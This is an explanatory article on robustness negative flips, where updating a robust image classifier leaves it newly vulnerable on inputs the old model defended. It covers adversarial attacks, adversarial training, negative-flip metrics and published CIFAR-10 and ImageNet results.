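# Negative flips in adversarial robustness after model updates, and training methods that prevent them

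## Robust classifiers, adversarial examples and model updates

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer when someone has tampered slightly with its input. A robustness negative flip is an input on which an attack failed against the old classifier but succeeds against its replacement. Because robustness scores are averages over many inputs, a new model can score higher than the old one and still fail on some inputs that the old one handled. Several training methods try to limit these flips.

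Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, a paper published in 2025, give a clear case. They took two publicly available robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and treated one as an update of the other. On 2,000 test images, an attack that could alter every colour value by about 3% fooled the old classifier 41.55% of the time and the new one 40.65% of the time. The new classifier also made fewer mistakes on untouched images (12.89% against 14.66%), so by both of the usual scores this is an improvement, if a small one on the robustness side. Yet on 6.30% of the images, 126 in all, the attack had failed against the old classifier and now worked. The gain of 0.9 percentage points is what remains after about 145 images moved in one direction and 126 in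 the other. (The update is a simulation. The classifier cast as the new one in fact appeared in 2019, a year before the "old" one.)

### Classifiers, losses and distillation

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

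The loss $L(y, f(x))$ measures how badly the output fits the correct class $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the image shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. Training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled examples. Each step computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is the same procedure starting from an already trained model, usually run for a short time with small steps.

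In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another model, usually alongside the correct labels. The technique was first used to transfer what a large "teacher" network had learned to a smaller "student" (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*). It adds a term to the loss that measures the distance between the two models' outputs on each training example. One simple choice is the sum of squared differences between their logits. Minimising this term brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's.

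Distillation with the old model as teacher can make an update less disruptive. But ordinary distillation copies the old model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers, and correcting those mistakes is a large part of why people update models. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts extra weight on the examples that the old model gets right.

### Adversarial examples

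An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker searches for one by trying to solve

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(y, f(x')), \qquad B(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input $x$, and the attacker looks for the one with the highest loss. The attack succeeds if $f$ misclassifies it. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. Most work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value, so $B(x)$ is a box centred on $x$.

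The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Digital images usually store each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 after rescaling to the range 0 to 1. The attacker can therefore raise or lower each red, green and blue value by at most eight steps. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square, and the attacker may change all 3,072 of its colour values at once.

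That last point partly explains why such small changes do damage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a model that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The $\ell_\infty$ distance stays at $\varepsilon$ regardless of $n$, but the effect on the output grows with $n$. They argued that neural networks are nonlinear but behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. As evidence, they showed that an attack based on this idea works very well and requires little computation.

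The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, once, and then shifts every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(y, f(x))).$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed for speed and should not be expected to find the best adversarial example.

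Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and projecting the result back into $B(x)$ if it falls outside. It commonly starts from a random point in the box, and an attacker who fails can try again from another.

Neither attack is certain to find the true maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that the image is safe. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD. These results give good reason to treat a failed PGD attack as evidence, though not proof, that the image is safe.

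### Clean error and robust error

Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets wrong. Robust error is the share of test inputs for which an attack within the budget causes a misclassification, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Because $B(x)$ includes the original $x$, any input that counts towards clean error also counts towards robust error, so robust error is always at least as high as clean error.

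A model's measured robust error depends on the attack used to test it. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Weak attacks underestimate robust error, so comparisons between models need the same strong attack. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

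### Adversarial training

The main way to lower robust error is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples computed against the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(y, f_\theta(x'))\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the attacked inputs. In practice the two alternate: attack the current model on a batch of examples, adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the results, then attack the adjusted model on the next batch. A classical theorem of optimisation (Danskin's) justifies taking the gradient at the worst-case input, at least for smooth functions. Neural networks do not strictly meet its conditions,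 but the worst-case loss falls steadily during training all the same.

The choice of inner attack affects how robust the trained network is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples, which cut a network's error under FGSM on handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget can overfit to that narrow kind of perturbation and have no resistance to PGD. They trained with PGD instead, which multiplies the computation needed because every step of the attack requires its own gradient. Starting FGSM from a random point repairs much of the weakness, and Angioni and colleagues use this variant, which needs less computation than PGD, when they update models.

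Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training but 87.3% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack. Later models have improved on these results, but less than one might expect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for a perturbation budget of 8/255. They average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

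So even the top model on that list fails under attack on about a quarter of the images, and the average model fails on nearly half. With that many failures, two models can have almost the same robust error but fail on rather different images.

### Updates and regressions

Developers routinely update models to adopt better architectures, as when they moved from convolutional networks to transformers, or to use new training data, which sometimes includes classes the old model has no output for. Security models also need updates because threats change. For example, people keep writing new malware, so a detector that isn't retrained becomes less effective. The updated model may be the old one after more training or an entirely different network.

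In software development, a regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it (the term is unrelated to statistical regression). In a classifier, this happens when the old model got an input right and the new model gets it wrong, which Yan and colleagues call a negative flip. A positive flip is the reverse, a mistake that the update corrects. The change in average accuracy reflects only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips.

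For a user, the negative flips can matter more than that difference. Yan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of photo software whose new version mislabels old photographs that the previous version labelled correctly. A new mistake can also break other programs that depend on the classifier's output. Yan and colleagues say this is why companies update trained models only sporadically, despite a steady stream of published improvements. In malware detection, a negative flip means that a legitimate program starts to set off an alarm or a known malicious one gets through.

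A regression in robustness is harder to notice than new errors on unaltered inputs. The new model may still classify the unaltered input correctly, so the regression appears only when someone runs an attack, and an ordinary accuracy test doesn't detect it.

### From churn to robustness negative flips

The practice of comparing two versions input by input grew out of a more general worry about instability. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 paper with an opening section on "The Curse of Version 2.0", defined the churn between two models as the expected share of inputs on which their predictions differ. (The measure has a forerunner: *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) traces it to work by Madani and colleagues in 2004.)

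Cormier and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. In the best case, the successor keeps every correct answer and fixes 1% of the inputs, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, it gets 9% of the inputs newly wrong and fixes 10%, so churn is 19%. They cared about churn partly because needless changes disorient users and partly because it increases the labelling needed to test a successor. In the best case, labelling ten of the inputs on which the models disagree is enough to establish that the successor is better, but in the worst case it takes almost 1,000.

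Churn is easy to measure because it needs no correct labels, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish repaired mistakes from new ones. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, focused on the new mistakes. They asked whether an update is compatible with the experience people have built up while making decisions with an AI system's help. On three high-stakes classification tasks, existing learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues proposed retraining with a penalty on new errors, and described the result as a tradeoff between performance and compatibility that developers can adjust.

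Yan and colleagues then named the new mistakes "negative flips", measured them on large image collections, and treated reducing them as a separate goal from reducing the overall error rate.

The work above concerned unaltered inputs. In a paper posted in 2024, Angioni and colleagues were the first to show that updating robust models also causes regressions of robustness. These regressions are harder to count because each input represents a box of possible inputs, and the attack has to run separately against each model. The paper also proposes a remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the better model while keeping it close to the old one on inputs where the old one resists attack.

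Researchers have since applied input-by-input counting to systems other than classifiers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looks for negative flips between versions of language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. *RAGFlip* (2026) covers retrievers, the components that find documents relevant to a query, and counts the queries whose results get worse when an operator replaces one retriever with another.

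## Why a more robust model can fail on inputs the old one defended

Angioni and colleagues observe that training lowers only the average loss, so it does not require the new model to give a particular answer on a particular input. A new model can therefore have a lower error rate and still make mistakes the old one did not.

How much the mistakes differ between training runs depends on how many good solutions exist. Some classical methods use a convex loss, which has a single lowest point, so every run ends with the same predictions. A neural network's loss can have many low points, as *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) explains, and each run can end at a different one. According to Yan and colleagues, these runs all minimize average error on the training data but get different examples wrong.

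Their main example compares two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks differed only in their random initial parameters. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If every difference is between a right answer and a wrong one, half of them must be negative flips, because the accuracies are equal. That is 5.2% of the 50,000 validation images, or about 2,600 new mistakes.

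Yan and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, and the negative flip rate was 6.44%. If the two networks' mistakes were independent, the negative flip rate would have been about 21% (69.76% of 30.29%). So the networks mostly fail on the same images, presumably because some images are hard for any network of this kind. Negative flips also occur when both networks start from the same pretrained weights. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights had a negative flip rate of 7.77%.

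*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves a result, for clean inputs, about training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. If the runs taken together are well calibrated, two runs disagree, in expectation, exactly as often as one run errs. Suppose 70% of runs label each file in some group as malware. Calibration means that 70% of the group really is malware. A randomly chosen run then errs on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the group, and two randomly chosen runs disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. With only two classes, exactly one run is right in each disagreement, and on average it is the old one half the time. A calibrated detector with a 4% error rate should therefore have about 2% negative flips after retraining with a new seed.

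### Keeping a whole region on the right side

The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. A negative flip on a clean input $x$ requires the new boundary to put $x$ on the wrong side. A robustness negative flip can result from a smaller shift in the boundary, because the attacker can choose any point in $B(x)$. The model is robust at $x$ only if all of $B(x)$ lies on the correct side, so it loses robustness if the new boundary cuts off even a corner of $B(x)$ far from $x$.

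Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, define the margin of a correctly classified input as its distance to the decision boundary. The input is robust if its margin exceeds $\varepsilon$. An update that takes a margin from just above $\varepsilon$ to just below it causes a robustness negative flip. (Small margins matter for clean inputs too: Ricci and colleagues note that slight boundary shifts can then overturn even confident correct predictions, a particular danger when an update adds classes.)

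A linear classifier with two input values is enough to produce the effect. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive. By the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues about linear models, the strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack on a point labelled +1 lowers its score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the point is robust when

$$w \cdot x + b > \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

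Take $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Let the old model's score be $x_1$ and the new model's $x_1 + x_2$. The absolute weights add up to 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, so a robust point needs a score above 0.25 before the update and above 0.5 after it. Here are three points, all labelled +1:

| Point | Old score (needs more than 0.25) | New score (needs more than 0.5) | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
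| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.4 | loses robustness |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.7 | gains robustness |
| (0.1, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.7 | gains robustness |

Both models classify all three unaltered points correctly. Robust accuracy rises from one in three to two in three, but the new model can be attacked on the one point that the old model defended. The attacker moves that point from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.05, −0.15), where the old model's score is still positive (0.05) but the new model's score is negative (−0.1).

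The new model also uses $x_2$, which is useful evidence but gives the attacker a second value to alter. After the worst attack, the old score is $x_1 - 0.25$ and the new one is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. The extra input therefore helps only where $x_2$ exceeds 0.25, the most the attacker can subtract from it.

The first point's margin fell from 0.3 to 0.2, even though its score rose from 0.3 to 0.4. For a linear model, the margin is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so anyone looking only at the model's outputs would miss the fall and think the point was safer than before. Xu and colleagues warn that in deep networks, too, a larger gap between logits does not necessarily mean a larger distance to the boundary.

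Images have far more than two values, and the boundary is close in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change reaches the boundary. They found more than 50 for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. To stay robust on an image, though, a new model must still keep its boundary away from that image in many directions at once.

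### Conflicts within adversarial training

Xu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training pushes the boundary away from every vulnerable input. They derived a formula for how fast an input's margin grows or shrinks as the parameters change, then applied it to a single step of adversarial training with PGD on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, starting from each of two partly trained networks. One network had been trained normally and had 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The other had been trained adversarially and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy.

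Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the ones that most need protection, the decision boundary was moving towards 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the training step was computed from those images. All inputs share the same parameters, so a step can lower the average loss while shrinking the margins of a sizeable minority.

These figures were measured at one point in training, on training data. A margin that shrinks in one step may recover in the next, so the figures aren't flip rates between finished models. But they do show that the conflict between inputs arises in adversarial training even without a change to the architecture or the data.

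### How much robustness varies with the seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then tested each network on the same 100 images with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. With a budget of 0.007, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. The gap between the best and worst network reached 83 points, so replacing the best with the worst would lose the proof on at least 83 of the 100 images.

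These numbers probably overstate the variation between robust models, because the networks had only ordinary training and the spread is largest at a budget where about half of the proofs succeed. At that budget, modest changes in margin change whether the proof succeeds for many images. On a second task, recognising frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points, compared with 0.198 for accuracy.

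Le and Cao report totals for each network, but they also split the 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. On MNIST, networks with more proofs on one half also had more on the other (the correlation was above 0.96), so some seeds gave better networks. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31. That would fit different networks being robust on different images, although with ten networks and fifty images per half, it could also be partly noise.

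However, much of an image's vulnerability seems to depend on the image itself. Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks with five seeds, both with and without adversarial training, and measured how far each image lies from the decision boundary. This distance varied less across seeds for a single image than across images for a single seed. If vulnerability does depend largely on the image, the inputs most at risk in an update are those whose distance from the boundary was already close to $\varepsilon$.

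Other comparisons still point to real variation. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), models trained on a skewed version of CIFAR-10 differed by up to 4.51 points in accuracy under a PGD attack, almost five times the spread in clean accuracy. The location of the weak points varies too. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compares networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy and resistance to attack, but different initial weights. One attack found adversarial examples scattered around the image, and the paper concludes that "each model has its own vulnerable spots". This is one reason to rerun the attack on each model.

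None of these figures measures robustness negative flips between two adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random seed. It is reasonable to infer from them that such flips occur, but any estimate of how common they are would be a guess.

### Architectures, training recipes and classes

Models with more similar predictions would have fewer flips between them, but robust training doesn't always make predictions more similar. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks trained for the same task learn very similar internal representations, whatever their architecture. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using several architectures at increasing levels of robustness. On ImageNet, the representations became more similar as robustness increased, but the networks' predictions on ordinary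 images agreed less.

Highly robust networks make more mistakes on clean images (ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.80% to 53.11% at the highest robustness level), so their predictions can disagree more often. But agreement increased relative to the range that the accuracies allow. Klabunde and colleagues also found that training a new final layer on the existing representations made predictions agree more, though it somewhat reduced accuracy and robustness. They suspect that the original final layers had not converged sufficiently. The measurements concern predictions on clean images.

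Changing the training method has a more visible effect on which images a model is robust on. In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues compared seven adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. They ranked test images by the probability a network assigned to the correct class under attack, averaged over training, and examined the hardest and easiest 30%. All the methods had low robustness on the hard images and high clean accuracy on the easy ones. They differed mainly in clean accuracy on the hard images and robustness on the easy ones.

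TRADES, one of the methods, has a setting that controls how much weight robustness gets relative to accuracy. When Ge and colleagues varied it, robustness on the easy images rose as accuracy on the hard ones fell, and vice versa. So an update that changes only this setting can produce gains on some sets of images and losses on others. These results are group averages, so they don't show any flips that cancel out within a group.

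Robustness varies more predictably between classes. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed a certified robustness score for each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 models. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the models, and "automobile" was the strongest in 10 of the 17. Models with higher average robustness tended to have a wider gap between their strongest and weakest classes. A higher average therefore doesn't guarantee equal gains across classes, though the wider gap doesn't mean that "cat" lost robustness, since every class may have gained by a different amount.

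Shah and colleagues suggest that certain classes are weak because of the data, not the training. A plausible reason, given in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), is that networks confuse similar classes more often, and cats look more like dogs, birds and deer than like cars or trucks. Standard adversarial training does not account for these similarities.

Shared weaknesses of this kind also reduce the number of flips. If the two published robust classifiers described earlier had failed independently, robustness negative flips would have occurred on about 24% of the images, nearly four times the actual rate.

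### Fine-tuning on clean data

An update can also lower robust accuracy overall. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer with ordinary pretraining on clean images and measured its robustness throughout using PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. A developer who replaced the step-400 model with the final one would see robustness negative flips on at least about 15% of the test images, because a net loss of that size requires at least that many individual losses.

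Li and colleagues measured the same tradeoff across seven fine-tuning methods, but their explanation for the decline is a hypothesis, which they motivate with a simplified linear model. They propose that the network first benefits from features learned in pretraining, then learns features of the new data that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to disturb.

Their starting network was not robust. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) starts from a robust network and treats losing that robustness as the main danger of fine-tuning all its layers. To prevent this, it adds a loss term that keeps the fine-tuned network's internal features close to those of the original. The added term helped retain robustness and considerably improved clean accuracy, although the paper attributes only part of the gain in accuracy under attack to robustness itself.

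## Measuring the loss of robustness input by input

Yan and colleagues measure regressions on unaltered inputs by the negative flip (NF) rate, the share of the $m$ labelled test inputs that are negative flips:

$$\mathrm{NF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x_j) = y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}^{\text{new}}(x_j) \neq y_j\big].$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class a model predicts for $x$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

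For robustness, Angioni and colleagues keep the formula but replace each test input with the result of an attack on it:

$$\mathrm{RNF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x'_j) = y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}^{\text{new}}(x''_j) \neq y_j\big],$$

where $x'_j$ comes from attacking the old model on $x_j$ and $x''_j$ from attacking the new one. The tester first attacks the old model on every test input and notes where the attack fails. Then the tester attacks the new model on the same inputs, from scratch, with the same method and budget. Every input where the first attack failed and the second succeeded is a robustness negative flip (RNF).

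An input counts as both kinds of flip if the old model resisted the attack and the new model misclassifies even the unaltered input. Angioni and colleagues found that these joint flips make up less than about 0.03% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.2% of ImageNet images. This fits the geometry, since the boundary would have to move from outside the box $B(x)$ to past its centre. The two rates therefore count almost entirely different images. When the new model newly misclassifies an unaltered image, an attacker could nearly always have fooled the old model on that image, so it counts as a robustness failure both before and after the update.

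### Why replaying old adversarial examples is not enough

Saving the altered images from the attack on the old model and running them through the new one would take less computation. The 2024 version of the paper by Angioni and colleagues already uses a formula in which each model is attacked separately, but its abstract could suggest reusing saved images because it mentions "previously-ineffective adversarial examples" that become misclassified. The published abstract refers to attacks on inputs instead.

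The linear example from the previous section shows how replaying a stored attack can miss a regression. The old model's score was $x_1$, the new model's was $x_1 + x_2$, and the budget was 0.25. The strongest attack on the old model at the point (0.3, 0.1) lowers $x_1$ to 0.05 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, because $x_2$ doesn't affect the old model's score. Both models withstand this attack, and the new model gives the stored point (0.05, 0.1) a score of 0.15. A fresh attack on the new model also lowers $x_2$, reaching (0.05, −0.15), and succeeds because the score falls to −0.10.

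Replay is the right test for a narrower question, such as whether a known collection of altered files that failed to fool the old model will fool the new one. It also usefully supplements fresh attacks, because it needs only one prediction per image. If a stored example fools the new model, the new model is vulnerable on that image even if the fresh attack failed. The reverse check can expose false flips. If an adversarial example made for the new model also fools the old one, the old model was never robust on that image.

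### Losses, gains and the average

The change in robust error depends only on the difference between losses and gains. Angioni and colleagues rank seven CIFAR-10 classifiers from C1, the least robust, to C7, and the update described at the start of the first section replaces C3 with C5. Their error and flip rates on 2,000 images imply these counts:

| | C5 resists the attack | C5 fails |
|---|---|---|
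| C3 resists the attack | 1,043 | 126 |
| C3 fails | 144 | 687 |

The old model's robust error counts the bottom row (831 images, or 41.55%) and the new model's counts the right-hand column (813 images, or 40.65%). The 687 images on which both fail appear in both totals and cancel when one subtracts. In general,

$$\text{new robust error} - \text{old robust error} = \mathrm{RNF} - \mathrm{RPF},$$

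where RPF is the robustness positive flip rate, the share of inputs on which the attack succeeded against the old model and fails against the new one. In this update, −0.90 = 6.30 − 7.20 percentage points.

The two robust errors alone only loosely constrain the RNF rate. It could be zero, if C5 fails only where C3 already failed, or as high as 40.65%, if every failure of C5 is new.

The counts also allow a test of whether the average gain is more than chance. If the two models were equally robust, an image that changed would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, so the 270 changes should split roughly in half. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, compares the actual split with this expectation:

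$$\frac{(126 - 144)^2}{126 + 144} = 1.2.$$

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 27% of the time. Angioni and colleagues do not run this test, but their published rates are enough to calculate it. The gain of 0.9 points is therefore within sampling noise, while 126 images that were robust before the update no longer are.

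The gain may still be real. If the same rates held on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the statistic would be 6.0. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports robust accuracies on the full set, measured with AutoAttack, of 53.42% for C3 and 54.92% for C5.

### Three ways to state the rate

The RNF rate of 6.30% is a share of all test images, including the 41.55% on which C3 was not robust. Of the 1,169 images on which C3 was robust, C5 lost robustness on 10.8%. This conditional rate better suits a user who relied on the old model's successes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* also calculates its "negative flip rate" as a share of the old model's successes, so its figures aren't directly comparable with rates that follow Yan and colleagues' formula.

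Yan and colleagues also propose a relative rate, because a model with few errors cannot have many negative flips. They divide the NF rate by the rate one would expect if the two models erred independently:

$$\mathrm{NF}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\mathrm{NF}}{(1 - e_{\text{old}})\, e_{\text{new}}},$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the two error rates. A value of 1 means that the new model fails as often on the old model's successes as it does overall. Smaller values mean that the two models tend to fail on the same inputs. Putting robust errors into the formula gives 0.063 / (0.5845 × 0.4065), or about 0.27, for the replacement of C3 with C5.

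The choice of denominator can change which update looks worse. Angioni and colleagues also tested an ImageNet update, with a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 images, that lowered robust error from 73.48% to 66.98%:

| Rate of robustness negative flips | CIFAR-10, C3 to C5 | ImageNet update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 6.30% | 2.88% |
| Share of images the old model defended | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| Relative to independent errors | 0.27 | 0.16 |

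The ImageNet update does less than half as much damage as C3 by the first measure. But the old ImageNet model was robust on only about a quarter of the images, and the update lost robustness on the same proportion of them as C3 did.

The relative rate also helps compare robustness with clean accuracy. Replacing C3 with C5 causes negative flips on 3.34% of clean images, about half the RNF rate, but the relative rate on clean images is 0.30, slightly higher than the 0.27 for robustness. Robustness flips are more numerous because robust errors are far more common, and the two models' failures overlap about as much under attack as on clean images.

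### Seven robust models compared

Angioni and colleagues took the seven classifiers from RobustBench and treated every ordered pair as a naive update, replacing one model with the other without further training. They measured robustness by running AutoPGD for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that Croce and Hein designed to work without manual tuning.

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice makes the attack weaker. AutoPGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks at set points whether to halve it. With 50 steps, the first check comes after 11 steps and later ones come at shorter intervals. AutoPGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not cut at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each cut, it returns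 to the best point found so far. Each step also keeps part of the previous step's direction.

The loss that the attack tries to raise matters as well. When a model is very confident, cross-entropy becomes so flat that its gradient rounds to zero, and the attacker no longer knows which way to go. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests appeared to have 79.67% robust accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. They therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which Angioni and colleagues use:

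$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the largest logit among the other classes, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is (1 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. It becomes positive when another class has a larger logit than the correct one. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so when two models are compared, neither looks more robust just because its logits are larger.

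The table gives the RNF rate, as a percentage of the 2,000 images, for each possible replacement. Robust errors are in brackets.

| Old model | New: C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (44.15%) | 0 | 6.20 | 4.90 | 4.25 | 5.40 | 3.65 | 3.25 |
| C2 (44.05%) | 6.65 | 0 | 5.15 | 2.80 | 5.25 | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| C3 (41.55%) | 7.75 | 7.70 | 0 | 5.35 | 6.30 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
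| C4 (40.90%) | 7.85 | 5.90 | 6.25 | 0 | 5.45 | 3.85 | 2.95 |
| C5 (40.65%) | 9.15 | 8.75 | 7.25 | 5.75 | 0 | 5.25 | 4.95 |
| C6 (39.45%) | 8.65 | 7.40 | 6.95 | 5.25 | 6.45 | 0 | 4.00 |
| C7 (36.70%) | 10.90 | 9.90 | 9.15 | 7.15 | 8.95 | 6.85 | 0 |

Above the diagonal, the new model is more robust on average, but all 21 of these updates still cause robustness negative flips, at rates from 2.50% to 6.30% and 4.4% on average. Similarly, the 21 updates that improve clean accuracy have NF rates from 1.32% to 4.09%.

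Average robustness is a poor guide to which replacement model will cause the fewest negative flips. C4 and C5 differ by only 0.25 points in robust error, yet the negative flip rate is 2.80% when C4 replaces C2 and 5.25% when C5 does. Choosing C4 over C5 would therefore nearly halve the number of negative flips.

These are published models with different architectures and training methods, so the rates may differ from those of a routine retraining. Angioni and colleagues tested four naive updates on ImageNet and found rates between 2.14% and 2.88% with the smaller budget.

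The table satisfies the identity above only approximately. The match should be exact, because the images lost when one model replaces another are the images gained when the replacement is reversed. The entry for replacing C5 with C3 is 7.25%, or 145 images, but the robust errors imply 144. The largest mismatch across the 21 pairs is 0.35 percentage points, or seven images. Separate runs of the attack would explain this, though other causes are possible.

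### How errors in the attack become flips

The RNF formula counts a model as robust on an input if the attack fails. A successful attack produces an altered input that anyone can check, but a failed attack may have missed one that the model would misclassify. Such a miss can create a false flip if it happens with the old model, or hide a real one if it happens with the new model.

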